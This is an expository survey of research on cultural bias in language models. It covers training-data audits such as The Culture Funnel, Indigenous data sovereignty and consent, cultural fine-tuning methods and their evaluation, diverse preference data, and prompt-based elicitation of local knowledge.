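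Web data also includes outsiders' depictions of marginalised cultures. In *AI Governance Shaped by Indigenous Peoples*, an opinion piece in the magazine *UN Chronicle* (United Nations, 2026), Park (2026) observes that an AI image of Indigenous people will probably show feathered headpieces and beadwork, much like a travel brochure. Few of the world's more than 476 million Indigenous people, who live in thousands of communities, look like that.

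Adding more pages that misrepresent a people would make that people more visible but also more misunderstood. A developer who counted mentions would record an improvement. To notice the problem, someone has to ask who wrote each page.

### Carrying an English design into other languages

Developers often reach a new language by extending a system that already works in English. Khanna and Li take up a criticism of this practice based on what philosophers and computer scientists call *language modelling bias*. A technology has this bias if its design makes it handle some languages less accurately than others, so that speakers of those languages have to simplify or distort what they want to say. Because the bias comes from the design, adding data does not remove it.

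Swahili and Japanese each have one word for raw rice and another for cooked rice. Some multilingual dictionaries link the words of every language to a list of meanings that English words express, so all four words are linked to "rice". A program that uses such a dictionary to translate from Swahili to Japanese can confuse cooked rice with raw rice. Translation software has made a similar mistake in Hungarian, whose speakers normally use one word for an older brother and another for a younger one. It translated "My brother is three years younger than me" into a sentence about an older brother who is three years younger.

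The bias can also come from how software splits text into tokens. The usual method looks for frequent strings of letters, which works well for English but badly for languages that build long words from many small parts. Models need more text in those languages to reach the same performance.

On this view, a company can add two hundred languages and still commit hermeneutical injustice, because speakers get a tool that cannot express distinctions they rely on. But most of the examples come from dictionaries and translation programs that are several years old. Current language models learn from text without a fixed list of English meanings, and a capable one should handle the Hungarian words for brothers. The criticism applies better to the still common practice of building a training set in English and translating it into other languages. A model trained on a Swahili translation, for example,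 learns to discuss the topics that interested English speakers.

### Fluency and cultural alignment

In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) tested whether models that speak a language well also reflect its speakers' outlook. If so, developers could concentrate on fluency and expect *cultural alignment* to follow, meaning the degree to which a model's answers match the knowledge, norms or values of a given group. The researchers focused on values, using the World Values Survey and its European counterpart, which put the same questions to national samples of adults. They took from these surveys the share of each population in favour of positions on subjects such as work, family and religion.

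The researchers asked each model to imagine surveying ten random people on a topic and to write down their replies, rather than give its own opinion. They asked in Danish, Dutch, English or Portuguese and did not name a country. GPT-3.5 then marked each imagined reply as for or against. The researchers checked whether the positions popular among, for example, a model's imagined Danes were also popular among real Danes. A correlation of 1 would mean that the model ranked the positions in exactly the same order as the population.

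The six models were three sizes of Google's Gemma and three successive OpenAI models. Gemma models with better language skills were also better aligned in all four languages. Among the OpenAI models, this held only in English. Danish and Portuguese showed no clear relationship, and in Dutch the more skilled models were less aligned. The highest alignment scores were only about 0.4. In Dutch, five of the six models came closer to American values than to Dutch ones, while none did so in Portuguese.

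This study found that fluency sometimes improved alignment, but not reliably, though later papers often cite it as showing that language ability and alignment are unrelated. The evidence for the Dutch decline comes from three models from one company, all now obsolete. How consistently a model replied when the researchers repeated a topic predicted alignment better than its language skills did, so some of the apparent cultural mismatch was noise. All four languages are European and have plenty of text, so the study doesn't show what would happen in Javanese, although it gives little reason to expect fluency to help more there than it did in Dutch.

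*MSQA* (2026) tested the factual knowledge of 21 leading models with 1,064 questions from native sources in 11 language groups, and found that strong general performance in a language can hide weak knowledge of the culture. Letting the models look things up gave only limited and uneven help with obscure facts. *CultureScope* (2025) reached a similar conclusion for Spanish and Chinese, and found that longer reasoning did not reliably make up for missing knowledge. Developers therefore need to know how much cultural knowledge the training data contain at each stage of training.

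### An audit of the training data

In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) at Cohere Labs, the research arm of the Canadian AI company Cohere, argue that most attempts to fix cultural problems assume that a model already has the cultural knowledge and only needs the right prompt. They think models lose this knowledge during training because post-training data contain so little of it. To measure how much cultural content the data contain, they had a language model, Cohere's Command-A, label 5.6 million items from ten public datasets by subject, task, place and type of cultural content, while a separate program identified the language. Four of the datasets represent successive stages of training. The last of these is a set of worked problems that teaches models to reason step by step.

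| Stage | Dataset | Items tagged | Marked as cultural | Approximate count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | CulturaX | 860,371 | 65% | 559,000 |
| Fine-tuning | Dolci Instruct | 1.51 million | 12% | 182,000 |
| Preference training | UltraFeedback | 61,931 | 18% | 11,100 |
| Reasoning | OpenThoughts | 109,918 | 0.8% | 835 |

In the bottom row, only about 835 of almost 110,000 reasoning problems had any cultural content that the tagger could detect. The low count is easy to explain, since 89% of the problems are mathematics.

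The overall cultural share rises from 12% to 18% between fine-tuning and preference training, yet Sahu and colleagues describe the preference data as less cultural. That is true within most subjects. In the humanities and arts, for example, the share falls from 49% to 36%. But mathematics makes up 42% of the fine-tuning sample and only 4% of the preference sample, which pulls the fine-tuning average down. If the preference data had the same mix of subjects as the fine-tuning data, their cultural share would be about 10%.

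The big drop after pretraining is harder to interpret. The tagger processed whole documents for pretraining, but only the user's prompts, not the answers, for the later stages. Sahu and colleagues reasonably argue that a cultural prompt will get a cultural answer, but a neutral prompt can get one too. A request for a wedding speech may mention no country, and the answer may still assume a white dress and a best man. A short prompt also has less room to mention a festival or a dish than a long web page does. Subject matter alone cannot account for the drop. If the fine-tuning data covered the same subjects in the same proportions as the pretraining sample, about 26% would count as cultural, still far below 65%. Some of that gap is probably a real loss, and some comes from the difference in what the tagger processed.

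The 65% figure describes the sample better than the text used to train a model. Sahu and colleagues took 100,000 English documents and 10,000 in each of the other languages, so Amharic had a tenth of the weight of English. Developers normally train on far more English than that.

### What counts as cultural

People often disagreed about the culture label. Three native speakers labelled 100 prompts in each of six languages, with separate sets for the two Chinese scripts, choosing among seven options. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), ranged from 0.24 in French to 0.57 in Korean. Researchers usually want at least 0.67 before drawing even tentative conclusions. In most languages, the tagger agreed with the majority of raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other, but in traditional Chinese its score was only 0.11. Some of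 the disagreement must have been about which kind of culture a prompt involved, which doesn't affect the overall shares because they depend only on whether it involved any. Even so, small differences between datasets mean little.

The label is also very broad. The tagger's instructions classed as cultural both an arithmetic problem about the cost of an Indian wedding in rupees and a request to translate a passage from Russian into Korean, so the tagger marked 95% of translation tasks as cultural. Questions that invite a stereotype also count, such as one in which an Icelandic man shows a Guinean man how to turn on a computer and the reader must say who is good with computers. A page claiming that the Lenape sold Manhattan for $24 would probably count too. Sahu and colleagues say they measured opportunities to learn about culture, not the quality of the content, so their figures cannot show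 how much of the material comes from outsiders.

The place labels are more reliable, since raters agreed on them far more often. They also show who is left out within a language. Among the cultural documents in Portuguese that the tagger could place, 74% concerned Brazil and 11% Portugal, so a developer who adds more Portuguese text mostly adds material about Brazil. The United States, Spain and France came next, ahead of Angola and Mozambique, where tens of millions of people live and Portuguese is the official language. In Spanish, Spain accounted for 32% and Mexico for 13%, although Mexico has more than twice as many people. Of the 50 places that appeared most often in the whole pretraining sample, one was in Africa and one in South America.

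Adding languages widened the range of places in the data, but after the first few it stopped raising the share of cultural content. The collection method affected that share more. Volunteers in many countries wrote the Aya Dataset themselves, and 68% of it was cultural, compared with 12% of the general fine-tuning set. The Aya Dataset is also less than a tenth of the size of the general set.

### Two training experiments

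Sahu and colleagues then used their labels to train versions of Tiny Aya, a small multilingual model with 3.35 billion weights. They took 50,000 English prompts from the fine-tuning set and translated them into the model's 66 other languages, which gave 3.1 million examples.

In one experiment, further training the finished model on only the 475,000 examples with a cultural label hardly changed its cultural scores. It gained 0.2 points on NormAd, which tests judgments of what is acceptable in different countries, and lost 0.8 on BLEnD, which tests everyday facts about them. Its score on BBQ, a test for stereotyped assumptions, stayed the same. Its accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 60 to 55.

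Translation probably explains part of these disappointing results. The 475,000 examples consist of only about 7,000 different prompts, all originally in English, repeated across 67 languages. None of the material came from people who live in the places concerned. Sahu and colleagues point out that earlier projects had more success with specially built cultural datasets.

In the other experiment, they kept all 3.1 million examples and added the labels to them. They took Tiny Aya before any post-training and trained it once with the labels and once without. In the labelled run, each example had its labels after the prompt and again before the answer. They randomly removed many of the labels from the prompts, so the model had to learn to infer them. Given a request for a formal email to a boss in Korea, it would learn to first generate a label showing that the task involved Korean social conduct,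 and then write the email.

Adding labels to otherwise identical training raised the NormAd score from 65 to 73 and the BBQ score by 6 points. The mathematics score did not change, and the BLEnD score fell by 1 point.

The 8-point gain is the largest of four results. Sahu and colleagues ran NormAd in English and in a multilingual version, each with and without asking the model to reason step by step. The labels added 8 points in the multilingual version and about 3 in English when the model wasn't asked to reason, but lowered the score by nearly 4 points in both versions when it was. Averaged over all four results, the gain is less than 1 point. Each figure also comes from a single run, so chance may have affected the results. On BBQ, the labelled model scored 47, still about 20 points below the finished Tiny Aya.

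### Are the data lacking?

The subtitle of *The Culture Funnel* is "You Can't Align What isn't in the Data". The experiment with labels is in tension with that claim because it added no cultural content. Both versions of the model trained on the same questions and answers. If the labels did improve judgments about manners, the model must already have had the relevant knowledge and needed help to apply it. Sahu and colleagues began by criticising people who make this assumption.

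The BLEnD results fit the paper's subtitle better. Labels cannot supply a fact that was missing from the training data, and the BLEnD score did not rise. Scores also varied widely by country. When the questions were in English, the finished Tiny Aya got 63% right for the United States, 31% for Ethiopia and 23% for Nigeria. When the questions were in Amharic, its score for Ethiopia fell to 12%. So even on this benchmark, the model apparently contained some knowledge that it could produce in English but not in Amharic, though a small model's weak Amharic could also explain the drop.

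Neither experiment tests the claim directly, because neither added anything new. A proper test would add text by people in Ethiopia about their own lives to the training data and compare the result with adding the same amount of other text. Until someone does this at several model sizes, the audit supports only the narrower conclusion that post-training data contain few prompts about culture. Developers who want more will have to commission them, and some of the people they ask may refuse.

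### Who may say yes

Most developers have not asked communities for consent to train on their language data. According to ABC News, E.M. Lewis-Jong, who runs the Mozilla Data Collective, a platform where communities share language data on their own terms, called training on text scraped from the internet the "original sin" of many AI tools. Copyright is a poor remedy because it protects whoever wrote or recorded something. For example, a visiting anthropologist may own the rights to a recording of a chant, while the people whose chant it is may have no rights to it.

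*Indigenous data sovereignty* is the right of Indigenous peoples to govern how data about them and their knowledge are collected and used. One version is the OCAP principles (ownership, control, access and possession), set out by First Nations in Canada. Under these principles, a community collectively owns information about itself, much as a person owns their personal information. It controls how others gather and use that information, can see it wherever it is, and ideally holds the data physically. BetaKit's *How Indigenous technologists are building data sovereignty into AI* traces such standards to the federal government's long misuse of data to surveil and exploit Indigenous communities.

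In 2019, an international alliance of Indigenous data specialists published the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics). The principles were a response to the open-data movement, which wants data to be easy to find and reuse. The alliance argued that easy reuse mostly helps those who already have the means to exploit the data, though it did not oppose sharing itself.

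A web scrape fails nearly all of these tests. The company holds the copy and sets the terms, and the community usually cannot find out whether the scrape includes its words. Pretraining also spreads each text's influence over billions of weights, so a developer cannot simply remove one text from a trained model. If a community withdraws its consent, the developer can leave the text out of the next model, but the current one stays as it is. Consent therefore means little unless the developer obtains it before training.

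### What consent has looked like in practice

The best-known case comes from Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand. In 2021 it released a program that transcribes spoken Māori with 92% accuracy, better than the large technology companies managed at the time. IC Magazine's *Indigenous Futures in Artificial Intelligence* attributes this to decades of work to revive the language. Te Hiku combined its archive of recordings with new ones from fluent speakers, who had reason to trust a Māori organisation with their voices. Te Hiku's co-director Peter-Lucas Jones compares data to land and warns that without control over it, "we will be landless in the digital world, too."

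Te Hiku shares its work under a licence named after *kaitiakitanga*, the Māori principle of guardianship. Anyone who wants the data has to ask, and Te Hiku grants access to projects that respect Māori values and pass the benefits back to Māori. This is much stricter than an open licence, but Te Hiku's example shows that requiring consent need not make the technology worse.

The example has limits. Training a program to transcribe speech takes far less data than training a general chatbot, so other communities could copy Te Hiku's transcription program more easily than they could build a rival to ChatGPT. A licence also works only if people respect it, and it doesn't protect Māori text already in a web archive. The Māori technologist Amber Craig fears that companies will take such material and sell it back to her people as an account of their own knowledge and genealogy. Hill (2026) reports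 in *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI’s grab for Indigenous knowledge* that Craig's community at Papawai Marae is looking for ways to recover data about its land and water and store it on its own land.

Others avoid the large models. At a gathering at Mila, an AI institute in Montréal, Indigenous developers showed tools that run inside a community and send no data outside it, including a dental-care app and a teaching platform trained on cultural knowledge. Such tools give a community real control, but they don't improve the answers everyone else will get when they ask the big chatbots about that community.

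Verhulst, Harris and colleagues, in *Navigating Indigenous Data Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, look for a way to include communities in AI without extracting their knowledge. They favour *data commons*, in which a community sets the conditions for access to a shared collection. UNESCO, Microsoft and The GovLab, a research group that works on data policy, took up the idea at a meeting in New York in September 2026, and UNESCO published the conclusions in October. AIthropology Lab's *Whose Knowledge?* (2026) notes that the proposal is not binding. So far there is only a six-month programme of training and mentoring for five or six Indigenous-led projects, and one of the organisers is a technology company with an interest in the outcome.

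The Gates Foundation's language coalition, which it also announced in September 2026, is far larger. It has 60 partners, including Anthropic, Google and the OpenAI Foundation, and aims to reach more than 3 billion people in five years. At the launch, the partners had set this target but had not yet decided who would govern the coalition. Under the CARE and OCAP principles, that is the wrong order, because the people whose languages the coalition plans to collect should help set the target.

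### Refusal and the cost of absence

Consent means little unless communities can also refuse. Park argues that some knowledge should stay under a community's own rules and that some should not be digitised at all. In Mexico, Aguilar Gil asks whether her language needs AI at all, given the water, energy and minerals AI consumes, and says communities should answer that themselves. Marco Martínez, an Ayuujk activist, sees no point in having the language in these systems "if the code does not belong to us". He also rejects the idea that a language revives once a machine has learned it. Languages survive when parents pass them on to their children, and a chatbot can distract people from that.

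Aguilar Gil holds that all languages have an equal right to be used everywhere, and that nobody would dispute including them in AI if digital technology were a common good with fair access for all. She leaves open how activists can resist the current system without falling into what AIthropology Lab calls "a paralysing purism". In May 2026, fifteen digital activists who speak Tsotsil, Tseltal and Ch'ol met in Chiapas to discuss whether and how they wanted to engage with AI. Developers rarely give communities the chance to have that discussion before building something.

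When a community keeps its language out of the training corpus, some of its members are worse off. The Gates Foundation warned that if a pregnant woman in Malawi says her water has broken, a model with poor language data could translate this as saying she has "thrown away water". A midwife who relied on that translation might not come. An executive at Anthropic acknowledged in September 2026 that the company's products lag in many African languages. As clinics and government offices adopt such systems, people who speak only a language that the systems handle badly will get worse service, and many of them will have had no say in whether their language was included.

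The benefits of taking part are not guaranteed either. Krystal Tsosie, a geneticist and member of the Navajo Nation, told the Montréal gathering that companies use health data from Indigenous communities and then often sell the resulting treatments at prices those communities cannot afford. Similarly, a community that contributes its language may get a better translation tool or may only end up paying more, and it has little control over the outcome unless it negotiates terms before contributing.

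The case for refusal is strongest where disclosure would harm the whole group and outsiders have no urgent need to know, as with ceremonies and burial places. It is weakest for everyday speech about pain, medicine and legal rights, where an individual speaker may badly need a model that works in their language. A community can treat these differently, for example by licensing its medical vocabulary but withholding its songs. But a council of elders, activists and a nineteen-year-old who wants homework help in Tsotsil may disagree about who decides, and any of them might be speaking for people who never chose them, which was Spivak's worry about representation.

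Refusal also cannot keep a community out of a model's answers. If a community withholds its own account, the model will still answer questions about it from outsiders' accounts in the corpus, such as missionaries' grammars and tourists' blogs. Respecting a refusal therefore requires more than leaving out the withheld material. The developer can also remove or give less weight to outsiders' accounts that the community disputes, and train the model to reply that a ceremony is private when someone asks for its details.

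## Fine-tuning a model on cultural knowledge and preferences

A developer who wants a chatbot to say that a ceremony is private would normally fine-tune it. Fine-tuning can also teach a model facts, opinions or manners. It costs far less than pretraining, so many researchers have used it to try to correct a model's cultural leanings.

### How to make a cultural training set

Building a cultural fine-tuning set means choosing a source, turning it into question-answer pairs, and often generating more pairs from those, because a good source may yield only a few dozen.

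Surveys are the easiest source to convert into training data. *CultureLLM* (Li, Sitaram and colleagues, 2024) took 50 questions from the World Values Survey and gave each one a single correct answer per culture. When asked whether "men make better political leaders than women do", the English-language model learned to disagree and the Arabic one learned to strongly agree. The Arabic answers were averages for Jordan and Iraq, so the model did not learn the views of Iraqi women who disagreed. GPT-4 then reworded the questions to produce about 500 more, and a filter removed versions that strayed too far from the original meaning. The filter was not strict, since it passed a version that changed "make my parents proud" to "bring vanity to my parents". Training each model cost about $6.

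Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Surveys to Narratives*, trained models on Wikipedia articles, which supply background on a culture. One article defines Arab culture as the culture of the Arabs, from the Atlantic to the Arabian Sea, which can teach a model geography but little about how to behave. They also used NormAd, a collection of etiquette cases that Sahu and colleagues used as a test. Each case connects a custom to a situation. In one, Elena texts her British friend Tom before visiting and asks whether he needs her to leave by a certain time, and the model has to judge whether this is socially acceptable.

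A third source is what people write online about their own customs. *CultureBank* (2024) collects about 23,000 short descriptions from TikTok and Reddit. An entry might record that Moroccan hosts keep refilling a guest's tea glass. Raters checked whether they could trace a sample of the claims online, but not whether the claims were true, because self-reported customs are hard to verify. A model trained on these entries learns customs as social media users describe them and misses the accounts of people who don't post.

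Developers can also have a language model write the examples. In *CulturePark* (2024), a model plays characters from different cultures who discuss survey questions, and the researchers turn the dialogues into training data. In one dialogue, Abdul and Lily discuss making one's parents proud, and Lily decides that she wants "a balance between family expectations and personal happiness". A model trained on these dialogues learns a conciliatory tone and some arguments on each side. But Abdul's lines are another model's portrayal of an Arab, which Spivak would have distinguished from an Arab speaking for himself.

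Most of these projects then train an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights, and leave the original weights unchanged. In place of a block of weights W, the model uses W + BA, where B and A are thin blocks that training adjusts. Adilazuarda and colleagues chose a size at which the adapter for a block of nearly 17 million weights has only about 520,000. A developer can therefore keep one model and switch adapters for different cultures.

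### Surveys and stories

Adilazuarda and colleagues trained adapters for ten cultures and tested them on about 68,600 texts, mostly by having them classify posts as offensive or not. They measured performance with F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and are high only if a model flags most offensive posts and few harmless ones.

If an adapter has learned Korean norms, it should do better on Korean posts than the other nine adapters. For each culture, the researchers divided the score of its own adapter by the score of the best adapter, then averaged the ten results. An average of 1 would mean that every adapter was the best on its own culture. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, reached only 0.76 after training on survey answers. The Spanish adapter was the best on eight of the ten cultures. On Arabic posts, the Arabic adapter's score was 42% of the Spanish adapter's.

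So the adapters mostly hadn't learned about the cultures they were trained on. Part of what they had learned was to follow instructions, as the share of unusable replies fell from 21% to 11%. Replying in the right format raises a score in any language, which is one reason a gain on a cultural test may have little to do with culture.

Another reason is that a survey records what people say they value, while detecting offence requires judging behaviour. Li and colleagues relied on a psychological theory that people act in line with their attitudes, but Adilazuarda and colleagues cite research showing that people often don't. When they added NormAd's stories to the survey answers, Llama's distinctiveness rose to 0.89 and its F1 score rose from 30 to 41.

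They conclude that narratives consistently make the adapters more distinctive, but their figures support this only for NormAd combined with the survey. Adding Wikipedia as well brought Llama back down to 0.76 and left Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen below their survey-only results. On offence detection, Gemma and Qwen scored slightly lower after every kind of training than with none, so the evidence that stories help with this task comes from one small model, Llama.

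### Training for the task itself

In *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) try to solve the problem by making the training examples resemble the eventual task. Their system, CultureManager, uses GPT-4o to write web searches about a culture and a task, such as Chinese views of gender for a task on detecting gender bias. A search program collects and summarises pages, and GPT-4o turns the summaries into labelled examples, about 1,000 per culture. Each culture has its own adapter. For each text, the model itself predicts which culture it belongs to, and the system switches on that culture's adapter, or none if nothing fits.

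The study tested Llama-3.1-8B on two tasks for each of five cultures and ran each kind of training five times. The table gives average F1 scores. "Prompt only" means the model was instructed to consider the cultural context but was not fine-tuned.

| Culture | Untrained | Prompt only | Survey training (CultureLLM's method) | CultureManager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 31 | 56 | 50 | 57 |
| Bengali | 48 | 49 | 46 | 52 |
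| Chinese | 30 | 28 | 32 | 50 |
| Spanish | 48 | 53 | 53 | 55 |
| Turkish | 44 | 57 | 59 | 62 |

CultureManager beat survey training in every row. But a prompt also produced most of its gain over the untrained model in Arabic, and averaged over the five cultures, the prompt did slightly better than survey training. The large Chinese gain came from gender-bias detection, where results varied widely between runs, and spam detection, which rose from 43 to 64 but has little to do with understanding Chinese culture. On a Llama model nearly nine times as large, the gain in Arabic shrank to 2.5 points, while the Bengali score still rose from 33 to 51.

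The system chose the right adapter more than 95% of the time on most tasks. Recognising the language was usually enough to do this, because the five cultures' test posts came from datasets in five different languages. Language alone would not identify the culture of a Lenape user who writes in English, or distinguish a Moroccan from an Iraqi when both write in standard Arabic.

Nobody checked the training examples by hand. Zhang and colleagues assume that the GPT model's alignment makes them trustworthy, although their project starts from the premise that mainstream models have a Western bias. One example labels as "True" the claim that Germans strictly follow rules at work, which many Germans would recognise as a cliché.

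Developers can also choose better examples from existing data, if they know what to look for. Masoud, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Dataset Linguistic Structure in the Cultural Awareness*, looked for measurable properties of training data that predict gains in cultural awareness. They took 9 to 13 training sets each in Arabic, Japanese and Chinese, measured properties such as vocabulary variety and similarity of meaning, and combined the measures into three scales per language. They then trained three models on each set. No scale predicted improvement across languages, models and tests.

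They also trained models on examples from the high or low end of each scale and compared them with models trained on random examples. In Japanese, models trained on the high end of the scale for similarity of meaning did better in 8 of 15 comparisons and worse in one. The best Arabic scale mostly reflected richness of vocabulary. Models trained on its high end did better in nine comparisons and worse in two, but those trained on its low end did almost as well, with eight better and three worse, so rich vocabulary cannot be what helped. None of the measures reflects who wrote a text or whether it is true, so a polished set of stereotypes could score the same as an honest account.

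### A test based on UNESCO's categories

Most of these tests cover offence, values or etiquette. In *AlignCultura*, Kashyap, Dras and Naseem (2026) sorted 1,500 English prompts by UNESCO's categories for cultural statistics, from crafts and dance to libraries, to cover culture more broadly. The coverage is very uneven, with about half of the prompts on festivals and only one each on opera, musical instruments and historical sites.

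The study counted an answer as a failure if it stereotyped a culture, treated a varied culture as uniform, hedged so much that it said nothing specific, or applied one culture's norms to another. CultureLLM failed on 41% of prompts and CulturePark on 36%, compared with 55% for Qwen3-8B and 53% for a small DeepSeek model, neither of which had cultural training. The lower failure rates suggest that fine-tuning helps, but the models also differ in other ways. A fair test would compare the same model before and after cultural training. Claude 3 Opus, a general-purpose model, slightly beat CulturePark on the study's overall score for helpful, harmless and honest answers.

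The standard for a good answer is also doubtful. GPT-4.1 wrote the reference answers and a small Llama model approved them, while people only checked how the prompts were sorted. Kashyap and colleagues' example of a good answer about whether to serve alcohol at family gatherings begins, "Practices around alcohol vary across cultures and families," and advises respect for everyone's preferences. It doesn't name any culture or explain why anyone abstains, so it comes close to the empty hedging that the researchers count as a failure.

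### Models built in India

Several countries have built their own language models, partly to avoid relying on Western ones. *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such models fit local culture better. It compared six models built for Indian users with six global ones, including the base models of some of the Indian ones.

On a map of values based on ten World Values Survey questions, every Indian model was further from the average Indian than the average American was when the models were asked in English without special prompting. On 94 questions where Indian and American opinion differs, three of the six Indian models leaned significantly toward American answers, and the other three leaned neither way. Asking in Hindi changed the opinion results very little, so how well the models understood the questions in English does not fully explain these results.

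Comparing models before and after fine-tuning is more informative. On CulturalBench, a multiple-choice quiz with questions such as which Hindu god people worship in the form of a monkey, three of four Indian models scored lower on questions about India than the models they were built from. Gajendra fell from 57% to 45%, Airavata from 57% to 52%, and Sarvam-M from 81% to 79%. Aryabhatta rose from 50% to 53%, but it did worse than its starting model on a closely related test, NormAd's Indian etiquette cases.

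Sarvam-M had the largest drop on those etiquette cases, from 61% to 35%, close to the 33% expected from guessing. In one case, a guest in India passes the salt with only her left hand. The original model correctly judged this unacceptable, but Sarvam-M accepted it. There were only 29 Indian cases, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues also compared the Indian models with chat-trained versions of the models they were built from, but the builders often started from versions without chat training. Some of the loss may therefore reflect weaker post-training in general, though Sarvam-M improved slightly on the American cases.

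Agarwal and colleagues suspect that the training data is the cause. The builders of Airavata, Gajendra and another model, Nanda, machine-translated English instruction sets into Indian languages and had little original text to add. In Sahu and colleagues' experiment, translated cultural prompts barely changed the scores, which is consistent with this explanation, but nobody has yet tested it by training the same model on an equal amount of original Indian material.

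The opinion questions also raise doubt about whether a model should be trained to match a population's views. On one question, 53% of Indian respondents called military rule a somewhat or very good way to govern, compared with 17% of Americans. Sarvam-M gave 98% of its probability to "very bad", which is more one-sided than either population. Few people would want a developer to fix this by training the model to favour military rule. A model can describe Indian opinion accurately, including how divided it is, without adopting the majority view.

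### When raters disagree

In preference training, raters often disagree for good reasons. Suppose someone asks how to refuse a second helping at a friend's house. Answer A is to say a plain "no, thank you", and Answer B is to take a little, because a refusal might hurt the host. Ten people rate the answers, seven from a country where a plain refusal is polite and three from one where it isn't.

| Raters | Prefer A | Prefer B |
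|---|---|---|
| Seven from the first country | 6 | 1 |
| Three from the second country | 0 | 3 |
| All ten | 6 | 4 |

A developer who pools the votes gets a 60% preference for A. As with the vote on the Manhattan deal, training the model hard on this result can make it recommend A almost every time, even to guests in the second country, where every rater rejected it. Recruiting three more people there who also prefer B would change the total to 7–6 for B, and the model would then give the wrong advice in the first country. Recruiting more diverse raters therefore only changes which group is outvoted. To serve both groups, the developer has to keep the votes separate or train the model to take account of where the guest is.

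This requires a record of who gave each rating. Many older datasets lack one, and they also drew on narrow groups of people. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes a project in which more than 13,000 volunteers contributed in 35 languages, but 89% of those who rated answers were men, and the median age was 26.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) was an early attempt to do better. It asked 1,500 people to talk to language models about values and controversial subjects, and linked every rating to a profile of the person who gave it. It gave no guidelines on what makes an answer good, so that participants could apply their own standards. The participants came from 75 countries, according to *Beyond Consensus* (2026), but they all wrote in English. *PLURAL* (2026), which presents a newer dataset, criticises PRISM as heavily Western and limited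 in its diversity of values. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) used seven countries that had enough PRISM data to train separate scoring models, and the only ones outside Europe, the Americas and Oceania were South Africa and Israel.

Better recruitment does not help if the answers are too similar. If both answers tell a young woman to put her career before her parents' wishes, a rater who disagrees can only choose the politer one. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) shows that standard ways of collecting preferences cannot teach a model certain preferences. To address this, the paper introduces the Community Alignment dataset, whose candidate answers were designed to differ from each other. About 15,000 people in five countries took part. PLURAL's creators could draw nearly 54,000 rows from it for India alone, three times as many as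 their own dataset has.

How researchers use such data also matters. *PALMs* (2026) trains a separate model for each population in Community Alignment, after translating the Hindi, Portuguese, French and Italian entries into English. The translation makes the populations easier to compare but risks losing forms of politeness that the raters may have cared about. *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences* (2026) keeps the 22 countries of the Arab League separate, whereas CultureLLM used Jordan and Iraq to represent all of them. It also tests models only on combinations of country and topic that were absent from their training data, so a model can't pass by repeating what it memorised.

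Some evidence suggests that ordinary preference training makes later correction harder. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) examined activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. In pretrained models, average activations differed clearly between the answers that PRISM participants chose and those they rejected. This difference was much smaller or absent in the finished versions of the same models. The researchers infer that a model trained on one set of preferences becomes poor at recognising another, and so makes a bad substitute for human raters. Averages can hide differences that survive in another form, but the result is a reason to include varied preferences from the start.

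### Knowledge, stated values and tone

Fine-tuning can probably add some cultural knowledge. Zhang and colleagues also trained a Qwen model using web material and tested it on true-or-false questions from CulturalBench. Its F1 score rose from 38 to 61 on South Korea, from 48 to 57 on Turkey, and from 30 to 63 on Germany. But training on survey answers, which contain no facts about German customs, raised the German score to 59, so most of that gain must have come from handling the questions better. Survey training helped much less or not at all on South Korea and Turkey, so the web material probably did supply useful facts about those countries.

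The evidence on stated values is weaker. Three Indian models did not lean significantly toward American opinion, while all the global models tested did, so regional training may have weakened that lean. However, two of the three also scored close to chance on etiquette, and a model that answers almost at random will not lean far toward any group's opinion. None of the six had moved significantly toward Indian opinion in ordinary English use. It is also unclear how much we can learn about a model from such survey scores.

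Tone has been hard to change. Agarwal and colleagues gave 115 Indians the same writing tasks as in the autocomplete study, with suggestions from GPT-4o, Sarvam-M or neither. Essays written with Sarvam-M were only slightly more similar to unaided Indian writing than those written with GPT-4o. Sarvam-M's first suggestion for a festival was usually Diwali, while GPT-4o's was Christmas, but 92% of Sarvam-M's first suggestions for foods and public figures were not Indian. When one participant chose Indian Independence Day, Sarvam-M suggested celebrating with a barbecue. Telling it that the writer was Indian made all of its first suggestions Indian, but it still used phrases like "spices that tell a story".

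None of these experiments tested whether fine-tuning makes a model recognise a culture as a source of knowledge. A model can learn that passing salt with the left hand offends people in India, get full marks on the etiquette test, and still describe the custom to a foreign visitor as a quaint superstition.

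## Prompts and steering during use

When researchers asked GPT-4o in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, it answered "orange". When they asked what colour a pumpkin is in Japan, it answered "green", which is right for most pumpkins there. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a model can have local knowledge and not use it. If so, a user or developer might get better answers without new training data, by changing the prompt or by changing the model's activations as it writes.

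Veselovsky and colleagues call a prompt *explicit* if it states the cultural context, as in "I live in Turkey", and *implicit* if only its language gives a hint. They measure the difference between the two as

gap = P(local answer | English question with context) − P(local answer | translated question without context).

One of their questions is "Around here, what is the most common alcoholic drink?", with rakı and whiskey as the options. If a model gave rakı a probability of 0.9 when the English question began with "I live in Turkey", but only 0.6 when the question was in Turkish and named no country, the gap would be 30 percentage points.

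They tested seven models in English, Turkish, Russian, French and Bengali. Each question had two options, one of them American, and they asked it with the options in both orders. The gap was usually above 10 points, and it reached 68 in Bengali for Aya-8B, a model built to be multilingual. Larger models had smaller gaps. The 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 had a gap of 22 points, against 35 for the 9-billion one, and the larger Llama 3.1 had a gap of 20, against 37 for the smaller. Putting a single local word, such as "baklava" or "lira", before the question closed much of the gap.

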